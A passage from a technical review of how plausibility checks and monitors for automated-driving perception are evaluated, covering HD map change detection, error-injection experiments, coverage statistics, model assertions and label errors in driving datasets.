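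Real changes are rare, so the researchers kept them for testing and trained their networks on artificial ones. They took recordings with correct maps and altered the maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk or adding a bicycle lane. The most successful method draws the map from the camera's viewpoint, leaves out anything that lidar shows to be hidden, and stacks the drawing on top of the camera image. A network then predicts whether the two match. The method assumes that the vehicle's position is accurate.

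The best version recognised 72 percent of changed scenes and 74 percent of unchanged ones, an average of 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same network averaged 84 percent on artificial changes, so testing only on those would have overstated its accuracy.

The network would also raise far too many false alarms. If 50 of 10,000 scenes had changed, it would flag 36 of them, along with nearly 2,600 unchanged scenes. Only 1.4 percent of its alarms would be correct. Lambert and Hays acknowledge that the accuracy is still too low for use in a vehicle.

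A network given the map without camera images did little better than guessing. This is expected, because an outdated map was once correct and usually still looks valid. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) tests maps against rules about road design and automated driving, without a second map for comparison. Such rules can find defects introduced while making a map, but they cannot detect that a well-drawn road no longer exists.

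More recent results on crosswalks are no better. Du and colleagues use a network that classifies each map element as matched, outdated or new while the vehicle drives. On real crosswalk changes from the same dataset, it recognised 48.9 percent of changed scenes and 66 percent of unchanged ones, an average of 57.4 percent. This is close to guessing, although they call it robust. The older method averaged 54.1 percent in their test, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 73 percent above. Filtering out outdated elements still reduced the average sideways localisation error from 16 to 13 centimetres.

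Traffic lights may be easier because they are compact and have a regular shape. *Diff-Net* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a study from Baidu, draws the mapped lights as they should appear in the camera image and trains a network to compare the drawing with the photograph. The network marks each light as correct, missing from the map or no longer there. On 44 video clips with real changes, it chose the right category in 81 percent of cases. Running an ordinary detector and then comparing its results with the map achieved 56 percent.

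Giving the network the map as an input improves the result but makes its detections less independent of the map. The network may learn to predict a light wherever the map has one, so its agreement with the map is weaker evidence than a detection made without it. He and colleagues propose this method for keeping maps up to date, where a company can combine reports from many vehicles before changing anything, whereas a monitor in a single car has to produce a result within seconds.

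### Driving without an independent map

HD maps are expensive to make and maintain, so some systems build a map as they drive. An online mapping network predicts lane lines, road edges and crosswalks from current sensor data. The resulting map can't be out of date in the way a stored map can, but it gives the monitor little information about things the sensors didn't detect. If the network misses a traffic light, the light is also missing from the new map, and the monitor raises no alarm. Comparing detected lanes with the new map has the same weakness if one network produces both.

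*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) tries to find missed traffic signs without a map. It relies on the observation that when a detector misses a sign, the network often still shows some activity at that location. A second program checks which of these active regions contain a sign. This can recover a sign that the detector almost found, but not one that produced no activity in the network.

An online mapping network may also memorise places from its training data and so contain a hidden stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that about 80 percent of the validation images in nuScenes were taken within 5 metres of a training image. In one example, a network drew a side road that no camera could see, apparently because it had memorised the place. When training and test areas were separated, the accuracy score of a leading network, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100.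 On a larger dataset, it fell only from 65.3 to 55.2. A network that has memorised a street may keep drawing the old layout after the street changes, and the monitor has no date to check for the memorised layout.

Other systems give the network an old map to improve its predictions. *Mind the map!* (2023) simulates outdated maps by deleting half of the crosswalks and lane dividers, adding false crosswalks and slightly distorting the rest. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, 2025) trains a network both with and without map information so that it doesn't copy errors from an old map. This may improve the predictions, but a monitor that compares them with the same old map will still overestimate how well the two sources agree.

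Merging maps from repeated drives can remove random errors but not systematic ones. When Du and colleagues merged maps this way, their accuracy score on straight roads rose from 45.6 on the second drive to 57.6 on the third. But if the network always fails to detect a certain type of faded crosswalk, the merged map will lack it however many vehicles contribute.

A simple map from another source can be more useful for checking than a detailed one from the same network. A street map without lane markings can show that the network has missed a whole side street, though not that it has placed a lane half a metre off.

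## Experiments that inject errors into perception outputs

Researchers measure how many errors a check catches by adding errors of known size to a correct object list and counting how many trigger an alarm.

### How an injection campaign works

A typical campaign has six steps:

1. Take a correct object list, either from a simulator or from human labels on a recorded drive.
2. Choose the error's class, size, direction, duration and rate.
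3. Alter the list. For a persistent position error of 1 metre, software shifts the object by 1 metre at every time step. For a transient error, it draws a random number for each object at each time step and shifts the object only in, say, 10 percent of cases.
4. Run the checks on the altered list and the unaltered sensor data.
5. Compare the alarms with the log of injected errors to count detections and misses.
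6. Run the checks on a list with only normal measurement noise to count false alarms, then move on to the next combination.

Four error classes, ten sizes, five rates and two scenes already make 400 combinations.

The results depend partly on how alarms are counted, because the motion check may flag the correct entry that follows a wrong one. Buerkle and colleagues allow up to two time steps for a detection. Under a stricter rule, the later alarm would count as false and the measured recall would be lower.

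### Where to introduce the error

Researchers can also disturb the sensor data or the hardware that runs the network. This tests more of the system but gives them less control over which errors reach the object list.

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, injected errors into the camera images and the vision outputs of an early version of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. OpenPilot's own vision software was not public, so they built a simple lane detector. When they timed the errors to coincide with risky situations, artificial fog in the camera images led to hazards in none of 139 runs, while artificial rain led to hazards in 130 of 140. Directly altering the detector's output led to hazards in 539 of 540 runs. The fog test shows that this detector works in fog, but the test produces hardly any wrong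 outputs on which to test a monitor.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) simulated hardware faults in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* by flipping bits in the graphics processor while it ran NVIDIA's driving software. In 2,400 simulated drives, 1.9 percent of the faults changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and none made the vehicle unsafe. Another 7.35 percent crashed or froze the software, which is easy to notice. Most of the remaining faults did no damage because new sensor data arrived a fraction of a second later and sensor fusion and smoothing reduced their effect. A fault in a network's stored weights can last longer, because it affects every image until the software reloads the weights.

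Altering the output directly produces as many errors as the researcher wants, but it can't show how often the network itself makes them.

### Recall of the motion and lidar checks

Buerkle and colleagues used two scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One is a residential street that pedestrians cross at random, and the other is an urban intersection with pedestrians, cars and other vehicles. They also used real lidar recordings from nuScenes and added errors to the human labels. Each test contained more than 1,000 object states, where an object state is one object at one time step.

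| Injected error | Comparison with lidar | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent position error | Recall above 90% from 0.4 m with 0.2-metre cells, or from 0.7 m with 0.5-metre cells | Detects none |
| Transient position error | Similar, but levels off near 90% at the intersection | Recall above 95% from 0.4 m in one test |
| Persistent speed error | Detects none | Reliable above 6 m/s |
| Transient speed error | Detects none | Reliable above 2 m/s |

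The two checks complement each other well for position errors, and together they meet the stated safety requirement of detecting errors of 1 metre. They fall short mainly on speed, where the requirement is to detect errors of 3 m/s. For example, if the car ahead drives at 10 m/s but the object list always gives its speed as 14 m/s, neither check reliably detects the error, and the planning software overestimates how far the car will travel in two seconds by 8 metres.

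The nuScenes test covered only persistent position errors, because the researchers had no true speeds for these recordings. Occlusion again kept recall near 90 percent. Buerkle and colleagues expect higher recall in a real vehicle, where the object list would come from sensors and omit many hidden objects. The check would then have fewer position errors to miss, but the street would be no safer, because a hidden pedestrian could be absent from the object list altogether.

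The persistent-error test also favours the lidar comparison, because the researchers only moved objects away from the vehicle, and the check detects errors in that direction well. If half of a network's distance errors placed cars too close by less than a car's length, the check would miss them, and a recall of 90 percent would fall to 45 percent.

The injection rate matters more for the motion check, because a wrong entry causes no jump when the entries before and after it have the same error. If every shift is the same, 1 percent of errors go unnoticed this way at an injection rate of 10 percent, but 64 percent do at a rate of 80 percent. Buerkle and colleagues found that recall did fall as the rate rose. The motion check also did slightly worse at the intersection, where objects moved faster and in more varied ways.

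When the researchers added random noise to the pedestrians' positions, the lidar comparison raised no false alarms until the noise reached about 0.3 metres. They report precision above 90 percent, but errors were far more common in these tests than they should be on the road. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong, a check with 95 percent recall and 5 false alarms per 1,000 correct entries would have a precision of 16 percent.

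Buerkle and colleagues did not measure recall for missed or ghost objects in these experiments. They had studied both in earlier work, but with a more demanding type of occupancy grid, so those results may not apply to the simpler check.

### Faults that start in a roadside sensor

Geissler and colleagues introduced faults one stage earlier, in individual sensors and trackers, and looked for the effects in the fused object list. They first simulated a four-lane highway with 12 radars spaced 50 metres apart. They turned one radar by a few degrees without updating its stored direction, so its tracks ran off the road at an angle. This lowered the estimated probability that reported objects existed along a 100-metre stretch of road near the radar. The radar also missed more of the objects that its neighbours detected.

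In another test, they made one radar's tracker confirm tracks too early, which produced more ghost objects. This time the miss rate rose for the two neighbouring radars, because those radars could not confirm the ghosts. A monitor that flagged the sensors with the most misses would have flagged the two healthy radars.

The third fault was a blind spot on one of two lidars at an intersection, as if mud had splashed onto its cover. When the blind spot was large enough, that lidar's miss rate rose and the existence probability fell in the middle of the intersection. In this experiment, a neural network detected the objects in the simulated lidar points, so the object list also contained the network's own errors.

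Geissler and colleagues report a distinct pattern for each fault but do not report recall. They averaged the results over 5-second intervals (74 in the 370-second intersection recording) and looked for statistically significant differences from a fault-free run. The method therefore seems well suited to identifying a misaligned radar for a maintenance crew, but too slow to warn an approaching car about a single wrong entry. It also assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time.

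### From recalls to a single coverage figure

The weighted average that ISO 26262 uses for failure modes can also combine the recalls for separate error classes into one figure. The weights are each class's share of all errors, which must come from another source because an injection campaign does not measure them.

The following example uses recalls close to those of Buerkle and colleagues. For transient position errors, it uses the recall of the better check, since an error is covered if either check raises an alarm. As a simplification, it assigns persistent speed errors a recall of 0, because errors between 3 and 6 m/s are dangerous but below the detection threshold.

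| Error class | Recall | Shares, mix A | Shares, mix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient position | 0.95 | 40% | 10% |
| Persistent position | 0.90 | 20% | 40% |
| Transient speed | 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| Persistent speed | 0 | 10% | 40% |
| **Coverage** | | **83%** | **About 55%** |

Both columns use the same monitor. Its coverage is 28 percentage points lower in mix B only because persistent speed errors are more common there.

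The table also omits missed and ghost objects. If they made up half of all errors and nobody had measured recall on them, total coverage for mix A could be anywhere from 42 to 92 percent.

A perfect result on a finite number of trials also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a check really misses a share q of errors. The probability that it misses none in n independent trials is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−q·n)

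This falls to 5 percent when q·n is about 3. After n trials without a miss, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is at most

q = 3/n

1,000 detections in a row support a miss rate of at most 0.3 percent. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs 30,000 trials without a miss.

The trials have to be independent, and successive time steps are not. If 1,000 object states come from 50 pedestrians, and the check detects each pedestrian in either all of their states or none, the limit is 3/50, or 6 percent. The trials also have to resemble the situations to which the researcher applies the result.

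### Which errors cause crashes

Total coverage gives harmless and fatal errors the same weight. To find out which errors matter, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a self-driving car crossing a one-way street (*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h, and the self-driving car had to find a gap. The researchers altered the perception output in 9,661 runs and left it unchanged in the other 8,695.

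They measured the effect with odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without, and the odds ratio is the odds in the altered runs divided by the odds in the unaltered runs. About 1 percent of the unaltered runs ended in a collision, so a ratio of 5 means a collision was roughly five times as likely.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision |
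|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.2 |
| Output delayed by 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 |
| Distances wrong by a constant factor | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Ghost vehicles more than doubled the odds of a collision, which is evidence against treating ghosts as a matter of comfort.

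The values depend heavily on the layout of the scene, so the ranking could be different at another intersection. Rotating the positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds by a factor of 7.2, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. Hiding the first approaching car, or adding a ghost based on it, raised the odds by a factor of 6.1. Doing the same with the third car lowered them to about a quarter.

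Persistent errors had an odds ratio for collision of 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. The real difference is probably much larger. In the runs labelled as persistent, the software made a single random draw at the start and injected the error with a probability between 1 and 50 percent, so on average only 18 percent of these runs contained an error. If the rest had the normal collision rate, collisions were about 16 times as common as normal in the runs with an error.

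The same calculation casts doubt on the study's other measure, the smallest distance to another vehicle. This averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the persistent runs. Even if the distance had been zero in every run with an error, the average could have dropped by only 18 percent, or about 1.6 metres, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision counts show less sign of this problem, because injecting errors with a probability of 1 or 5 percent did not change them significantly.

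Harm estimates like these can serve as weights. If s is the share of an error class, h its harm and r its recall, then

harm-weighted coverage = Σ s·h·r / Σ s·h

Suppose missed and ghost vehicles are equally common, and a monitor catches 50 percent of the misses and 90 percent of the ghosts. Its unweighted coverage is 70 percent. Weighting each error type by its added collision odds from the table (4.2 for misses and 1.2 for ghosts) lowers coverage to 59 percent, because the monitor catches a smaller share of misses, which are more dangerous.

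### Searching for harmful errors

Random injection is an inefficient way to find dangerous errors. Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault in the outputs of Apollo's modules, such as removing an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. A single scenario had 2,400 time steps, giving 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all, at nine minutes each, would have taken 615 days.

They instead trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how one variable in the driving software affects the next. For each fault, it predicts the vehicle's motion one step later. Software then calculates the safety margin δ:

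δ = distance to the nearest obstacle − stopping distance

The search looks for situations in which the margin δ is positive without the fault but zero or negative with it. For example, a car with 40 metres of free road and a stopping distance of 35 metres has a margin of 5 metres. If a fault makes the car accelerate until it needs 42 metres to stop, the margin falls to −2 metres.

In under four hours, the search selected 561 faults from three scenarios. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 of them created a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian. These faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 time steps, typically when a pedestrian first appeared in the object list or when the car began to brake for her.

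By contrast, 5,000 random injections had caused no hazards. The 3/n rule would put the hazard rate at no more than 0.06 percent, but the search found 460 hazardous faults among about 295,000 possible ones in the three scenarios, a rate of at least 0.16 percent. The two results are compatible because the random campaign used a different mix of faults and different driving software. A result with no hazards is therefore weak evidence about errors outside the mix that was tested.

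Nobody simulated the faults that the search rejected, so the number of hazardous faults it overlooked is unknown. Perception checks would also miss many of the faults it found, because in 42 percent of the 561 cases the fault was in the throttle value or in the input to the controller that smooths commands. The obstacle class after sensor fusion accounted for 15 percent. The search never selected the camera's own object class, presumably because fusion with other sensors can compensate for such an error.

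The timing of an injection also affects how well a warning system seems to work. When Rubaiyat and colleagues injected errors into OpenPilot only in situations that a hazard analysis had identified as risky, it gave an alert before 69 percent of the resulting hazards, compared with 46 percent when the same errors began at a random time and continued to the end of the run.

### When detection prevents a crash

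A detected error can still cause a crash if the vehicle responds too late or in the wrong way. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with a newer version of OpenPilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They imitated the effect of printed patches that mislead its camera network. One error made the car ahead appear 10 to 38 metres further away than it was, and another changed the calculated curve of the road by 3 percent. They ran 120 simulated drives for each error type with each set of safety measures.

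Without any safety measures, every drive ended in an accident. The table shows the share that each measure prevented:

| Safety measure | Distance error | Curve error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
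| Driver, limits and emergency braking with independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The first two rows are among the clearest evidence for using independent data. The same braking software prevented five times as many accidents when it did not rely on the distance whose errors it was supposed to guard against. The 120 successes came from ten repetitions of 12 situations, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent drives, which would support a failure rate of at most 2.5 percent.

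Adding safety measures did not always help. With both errors present, the driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents, but the driver and all the measures together prevented only 52 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to emergency braking, which overrides the driver's steering. Their figures suggest that the drop is at least partly due to something else, because adding only the limits on acceleration and braking commands had already lowered the rate to 38 percent, and adding emergency braking then raised it.

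The simulated driver's reaction time also mattered. The driver prevented 48 percent of accidents from curve errors with the normal reaction time of 2.5 seconds, and 78 percent with a reaction time of 1 second.

OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 drives even without injected errors, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The experiments therefore test how well the measures prevent accidents in these situations, which isn't quite the same as how well they correct perception errors.

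### How realistic injected errors are

The main objection to injection experiments is that they use simple, independent errors, whereas a network's errors depend on the scene. A network is most likely to miss a pedestrian who is far away, partly hidden or wet from the rain. Lidar also returns few points from such a pedestrian, so a check against lidar is weakest for the same pedestrians that the network is most likely to miss.

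Injecting errors evenly across objects can greatly overstate a check's recall. Suppose a lidar comparison catches 95 percent of errors on clearly visible objects and 45 percent on barely visible ones, and 10 percent of objects are barely visible. Evenly injected errors then give a measured recall of 90 percent. But if 60 percent of the network's real errors involve barely visible objects, the check catches 65 percent of real errors.

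Injected errors can also be too easy to detect because they make an entry internally inconsistent. In the speed tests by Buerkle and colleagues, the wrong speed contradicted the correct positions, whereas a real tracker tends to make the two agree.

One way to answer this objection is to inject errors that follow the statistics of a real detector. Piazzoni and colleagues developed perception error models for this purpose. Such a model takes the true objects in a simulation and returns the list of objects that an imperfect perception system might report, without simulating any sensor. Nascimento and colleagues describe related models that learn from recorded data how errors persist over time.

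Removing objects at random can produce much shorter gaps in detection than a real detector does, even at the same overall miss rate. Suppose recordings show that a detector misses an object in 2 percent of frames if it found the object in the previous frame, but in 80 percent if it missed it there. Overall, it misses the object in about 9 percent of frames. A gap, meaning a run of consecutive misses, lasts five frames on average, and about one in eight lasts ten frames or more. If a researcher instead removes 9 percent of objects independently in each frame, the average gap lasts 1.1 frames and long gaps almost never occur. A rule against flickering objects will flag many of the short gaps, but during a long gap the tracker may drop the object.

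Error models address the part of the objection about time, and researchers can also build them to make errors more likely for objects that are far away or behind other objects. They are less convincing in other respects. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some versions start from objects that exist, so they can remove or distort an object but can't easily create a ghost.

A model of a single detector also does not reproduce common-cause errors. If it removes a pedestrian from the detector's output because of heavy rain, but the simulated lidar still measures her as if the air were clear, comparing the two will expose the error more easily than it would in real rain. To avoid this, researchers would have to model detector and lidar errors together, using recordings in which both were affected.

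Rare errors are also hard to model. If a detector missed an overturned lorry only once in the recordings, the error model has to estimate how often such misses happen and how long they last from that one case.

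## Tests on the real errors of neural networks

Researchers can test a check on the mistakes that networks actually make by running it on a real network's output and inspecting the alarms by hand. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) did this for six model assertions, none longer than 60 lines of code. A model assertion is a function that reads a network's inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is 0 if nothing looks wrong.

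### Six rules and 50 alarms each

For each rule, the researchers drew 50 alarms at random and checked whether the network had made a mistake. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the rule's precision.

| Rule | Raises an alarm when | Data | Correct alarms out of 50 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears and soon reappears | Street video at night | 48 | 87–99% |
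| Appear | A vehicle is present only very briefly | Street video at night | 44 | 76–94% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | Street video, nuScenes | 50 | 93–100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections do not match in the image | nuScenes | 49 | 90–99.6% |
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 50 hours of television news | 50 | 93–100% |
| ECG | A heart rhythm changes class and changes back within 30 seconds | Heart recordings | 50 | 93–100% |

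The camera detector was SSD, trained on still images, and the lidar detector was PointPillars. The ECG rule follows a medical guideline, so rules of this kind do not have to be based on laws of motion.

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, where p is the measured share, n the number of inspected alarms and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Fifty alarms are enough to show that the rules are usually right, but too few to rank the rules, because a rule with a true precision of 93 percent could still be correct on all 50.

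In the two incorrect flicker alarms and the six incorrect appear alarms, the network's boxes were right and the mistake was in linking them over time. If such linking mistakes count as errors, the flicker and appear rules both have 100 percent precision.

The data also made high precision easier to achieve. SSD had a mean average precision of 34.4 out of 100 on the street video and 10.6 on nuScenes, so even a randomly chosen nuScenes frame would probably have contained an error. The news researchers supplied recordings they already knew were problematic. If a better detector made a tenth as many flicker errors but the rule raised as many false alarms, the flicker rule's precision would fall from 96 to about 71 percent.

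### Confident errors and slow cameras

Kang and colleagues also looked at the ten most confident errors that each rule found in the street video. Some were at the 94th percentile of confidence, so only about 6 percent of all boxes scored higher. A monitor that flags low-confidence boxes would have to flag about 94 percent of all boxes to catch these errors. A vehicle missing from a frame has no confidence score, so for the flicker rule the researchers averaged the scores of the surrounding boxes. Because they looked only at the most confident errors, the result shows that confident errors exist but not that they are common.

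The flicker rule was not used on nuScenes because the dataset's frames are half a second apart. In that time, a car crossing the view at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres, more than its own length, so its boxes in successive frames don't overlap and a simple tracker can't link them. A passing van can also hide a pedestrian for exactly one frame, which looks like flickering, while a real 0.2-second gap in detection may fall between two frames and be missed.

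### From precision to coverage

Inspecting alarms gives no information about errors that raised none. To estimate coverage, a researcher also has to inspect a sample of unflagged outputs.

Suppose a check flags 1,000 of 100,000 frames with a precision of 96 percent, so 960 of them contain an error. The researcher inspects 500 of the 99,000 unflagged frames and finds errors in 10, or 2 percent. This suggests about 1,980 missed errors in total, so the estimated coverage is

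960 / (960 + 1,980) = 33 percent

The check is nearly always right when it raises an alarm, but it misses an estimated two thirds of the errors. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 10 errors in 500 frames. The true share of frames with errors could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.6 percent, which puts coverage between 21 and 47 percent.

Even if all 500 frames were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent under the 3/n rule. That would mean 594 missed errors, so coverage could be as low as 62 percent. To support a claim of 90 percent coverage, the researcher would need about 2,800 correct frames in a row.

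Random sampling is wasteful because 98 percent of the inspected frames turn out to be correct. The researcher can instead divide the unflagged frames into groups by how suspicious they look, for example because the detector's confidence was low or the check came close to its limit. Each group gets its own sample, and the researcher multiplies the error rate in the sample by the size of the group. The estimate is most accurate if the sample sizes n follow the rule

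n ∝ N·√(q(1−q))

where N is the number of frames in the group and q the share with errors.

For example, suppose 9,000 frames look suspicious and 17 percent of them contain an error, compared with 0.5 percent of the other 90,000. The total is again 1,980 frames with errors. The rule then assigns about 175 of the 500 inspections to the suspicious group and 325 to the rest. This reduces the standard error of the estimated total from 620 to 435 frames. Random inspection would need about 1,000 frames to achieve the same precision. The researcher doesn't know the error rates in advance but can estimate them from a small first sample.

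The sample should include frames from outside the suspicious group as well as from within it. Each error found outside the group represents about 277 frames, and both the check and the measure of suspicion missed these errors. The sample should also include many different drives, because neighbouring frames usually contain the same mistake. The inspectors should not know which frames raised an alarm, since that could influence what they see.

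The share of frames a monitor flags can differ from the share of dangerous events it warns about. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that flags every second frame gives a warning in every such case. A monitor that flags all frames in half of the cases and none in the others also flags 50 percent of frames, but it gives no warning before half of the crashes.

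Kang and colleagues report recall only for human labels. Scale AI drew 469 boxes in 1,000 random frames of the street video, and 32 of the boxes had the wrong class. A rule that a vehicle must keep the same class caught four of these errors, or 12.5 percent, with a confidence interval of 5 to 28 percent. The rule can't catch an error if the labeller gives a vehicle the same wrong class in every frame.

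A rule's coverage can also change when engineers use the rule to improve the network. Kang and colleagues used a flicker rule to correct detections automatically, for example by placing a missing box between its positions in neighbouring frames. They retrained SSD on 750 frames that had triggered the rule and 250 random ones, and its score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. The retrained network probably flickers less, so the rule's coverage may fall, because a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones it cannot detect.

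### Missed objects in labelled recordings

In a fully labelled recording, researchers can directly count the errors that a check misses, but they first have to decide what makes a frame wrong. Some earlier monitors predicted an average detection score for each frame, but an average can hide a single missed object. *LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring camera detectors, therefore counts a frame as wrong if any labelled object has no matching detection.

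Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, apply a similar definition to CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes. They consider road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the vehicle. They count a frame as wrong if any of these road users has no detection of the same class within 3 metres. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15 percent.

TRIM is not a plausibility check. It summarises the activity inside the detector over several frames and learns which patterns accompany a missed object. It still provides a useful comparison, because Buerkle and colleagues did not measure recall for missed objects in their injection tests. The table shows the results of the best version, with precision calculated from the other figures:

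| Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

To catch 95 percent of the wrong frames, the monitor has to flag 79 percent of all frames. Its precision is then barely above the 15 percent it would have if it flagged every frame. A vehicle could not brake for alarms this unreliable, but an engineer could use the scores to select frames for inspection.

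A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to have a high score.

A comparison with raw lidar points might do better, except on objects that returned few points. TRIM's results cover only misses, not ghosts or speed errors, and a detection more than 3 metres off counts as a miss.

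### Learning what is typical

A hand-written rule detects only the errors its author thought of, and someone has to choose its limits. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, a system that learns what is typical from existing labels. An engineer writes a few lines of code to calculate a quantity, such as the volume or speed of a box, and Fixy works out how common each value is for each class of object.

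To score a track, Fixy averages the logarithms of these likelihoods. In one example, a lorry appears in two frames with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 m/s. If the likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A higher score means a more typical track. To find objects that human labellers missed, Fixy looks for typical tracks that a network detected but nobody labelled. To find network errors, it looks for atypical tracks.

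The researchers tested Fixy on the public Lyft dataset and on an internal one. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked candidates really were objects without labels:

| Dataset | Fixy | Hand-written rule, sorted by confidence | Hand-written rule, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 69% | 39% | 32% |
| Internal | 76% | 71% | 49% |

Fixy's advantage over sorting by confidence is large on the Lyft data but small on the internal data. Kang and colleagues explain that the internal network had learned from audited labels, which made its confidence scores more reliable.

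A separate test shows that hand-written rules miss many network errors. In five Lyft scenes, the researchers first removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox rules had found. Fixy then ranked the remaining candidates, and 82 percent of the top ten were real errors, which makes about 40 errors if each scene supplied ten candidates. When the researchers instead chose detections with uncertain confidence scores, only 42 percent were real errors. Some of the errors that Fixy found had a confidence as high as 95 percent. In one case, a lorry's boxes overlapped from frame to frame, so the rules did not flag them, but the boxes changed in an unlikely way.

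Kang and colleagues measured recall in only one 15-second scene, which they searched completely for missing labels. Fixy found 18 of the 24 unlabelled objects, or 75 percent, with an interval of 55 to 88 percent. Kang and colleagues believe that this scene is representative, but a single scene cannot establish that. They do not report recall for network errors.

Because Fixy learns from typical values, it can also misrank rare objects. An overturned lorry has unusual dimensions, so Fixy may rank a correct detection of it as a likely error. When Fixy searches for missing labels, it may rank the same lorry so low that nobody inspects it.

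### Errors in the labels

*Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Stanford DAWN, 2022) reports label errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes the researchers searched. According to the paper, the labels came from a leading vendor that had also worked for Waymo, Uber and Cruise. In an internal dataset, both the vendor and the first audit had missed a motorcycle that was near the vehicle and visible for less than a second.

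Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled several well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects that the old and new labels had missed. The original labels lacked 41.5 percent of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1 percent in Cityscapes, another driving dataset. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas the original labellers had deliberately left out. The new labels still lacked 11.6 percent in KITTI and 3.8 percent in Cityscapes.

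Most of the objects missing from the labels are small or hard to recognise. The number of missing KITTI labels falls from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4 percent of the original labels, when only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class is at least 80 percent certain are counted. Another 5.5 percent had badly placed boxes and 1.2 percent had the wrong class. The original labels are therefore much more reliable for a monitor of large, nearby objects than for one of distant pedestrians.

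Missing labels can make measured coverage too high or too low. Suppose the labels reveal 100 network errors and a monitor flags 60 of them. If the network and the labellers both missed another 40 pedestrians, and the monitor flagged four of these, true coverage is 64 out of 140, or 46 percent, not 60 percent. The researcher also counts the four correct alarms as false. If the network instead correctly detects 50 unlabelled objects, the researcher counts them as ghosts. A good monitor doesn't flag them, so measured coverage falls from 60 to 40 percent.

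Labels can similarly affect a detector's score. With the new KITTI labels, the score of the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 points, probably because many of the detections previously counted as ghosts were real objects. YOLOv8-L's score fell from 74.7 to 26.7, which Penquitt and colleagues attribute to its training on the original labels.

They also tested software that searches for label errors. Inspecting every detection without a matching label found nearly all the errors in KITTI, but only 1.8 percent of the inspected detections revealed one. When only the most confident of these detections were inspected, precision rose to 57 percent and recall fell to 62 percent. Three methods that were more elaborate did worse, although such methods had performed well on artificial errors. This is direct evidence that success on artificial errors may not carry over to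 real ones, at least for label errors.

### Comparing a car's heading with its radar echo

Instruments can replace human labels for some quantities. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) uses a reference measurement system to test a check on a car's heading. A heading error of 5 degrees matters shortly before a crash, because a car travelling at 15 m/s would be 1.3 metres to the side of its predicted position after one second.

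A neural network first estimates the car's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement. The check then works as follows:

1. It determines which sides of the estimated car the radar can see, and divides the area along the sides into 10-centimetre cells.
2. It calculates how strongly each cell should reflect, with different values for wheels and bodywork.
3. It calculates how many radar points each cell should return. Wheels return extra points because parts of a rolling wheel move at different speeds, from zero to twice the speed of the car.
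4. It compares the expected pattern with the measured points using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match the other. If every point lies 20 centimetres further along than expected, the distance is 20 centimetres.
5. It repeats the comparison for headings up to 10 degrees to either side, in steps of 1 degree, and chooses the one that fits best.

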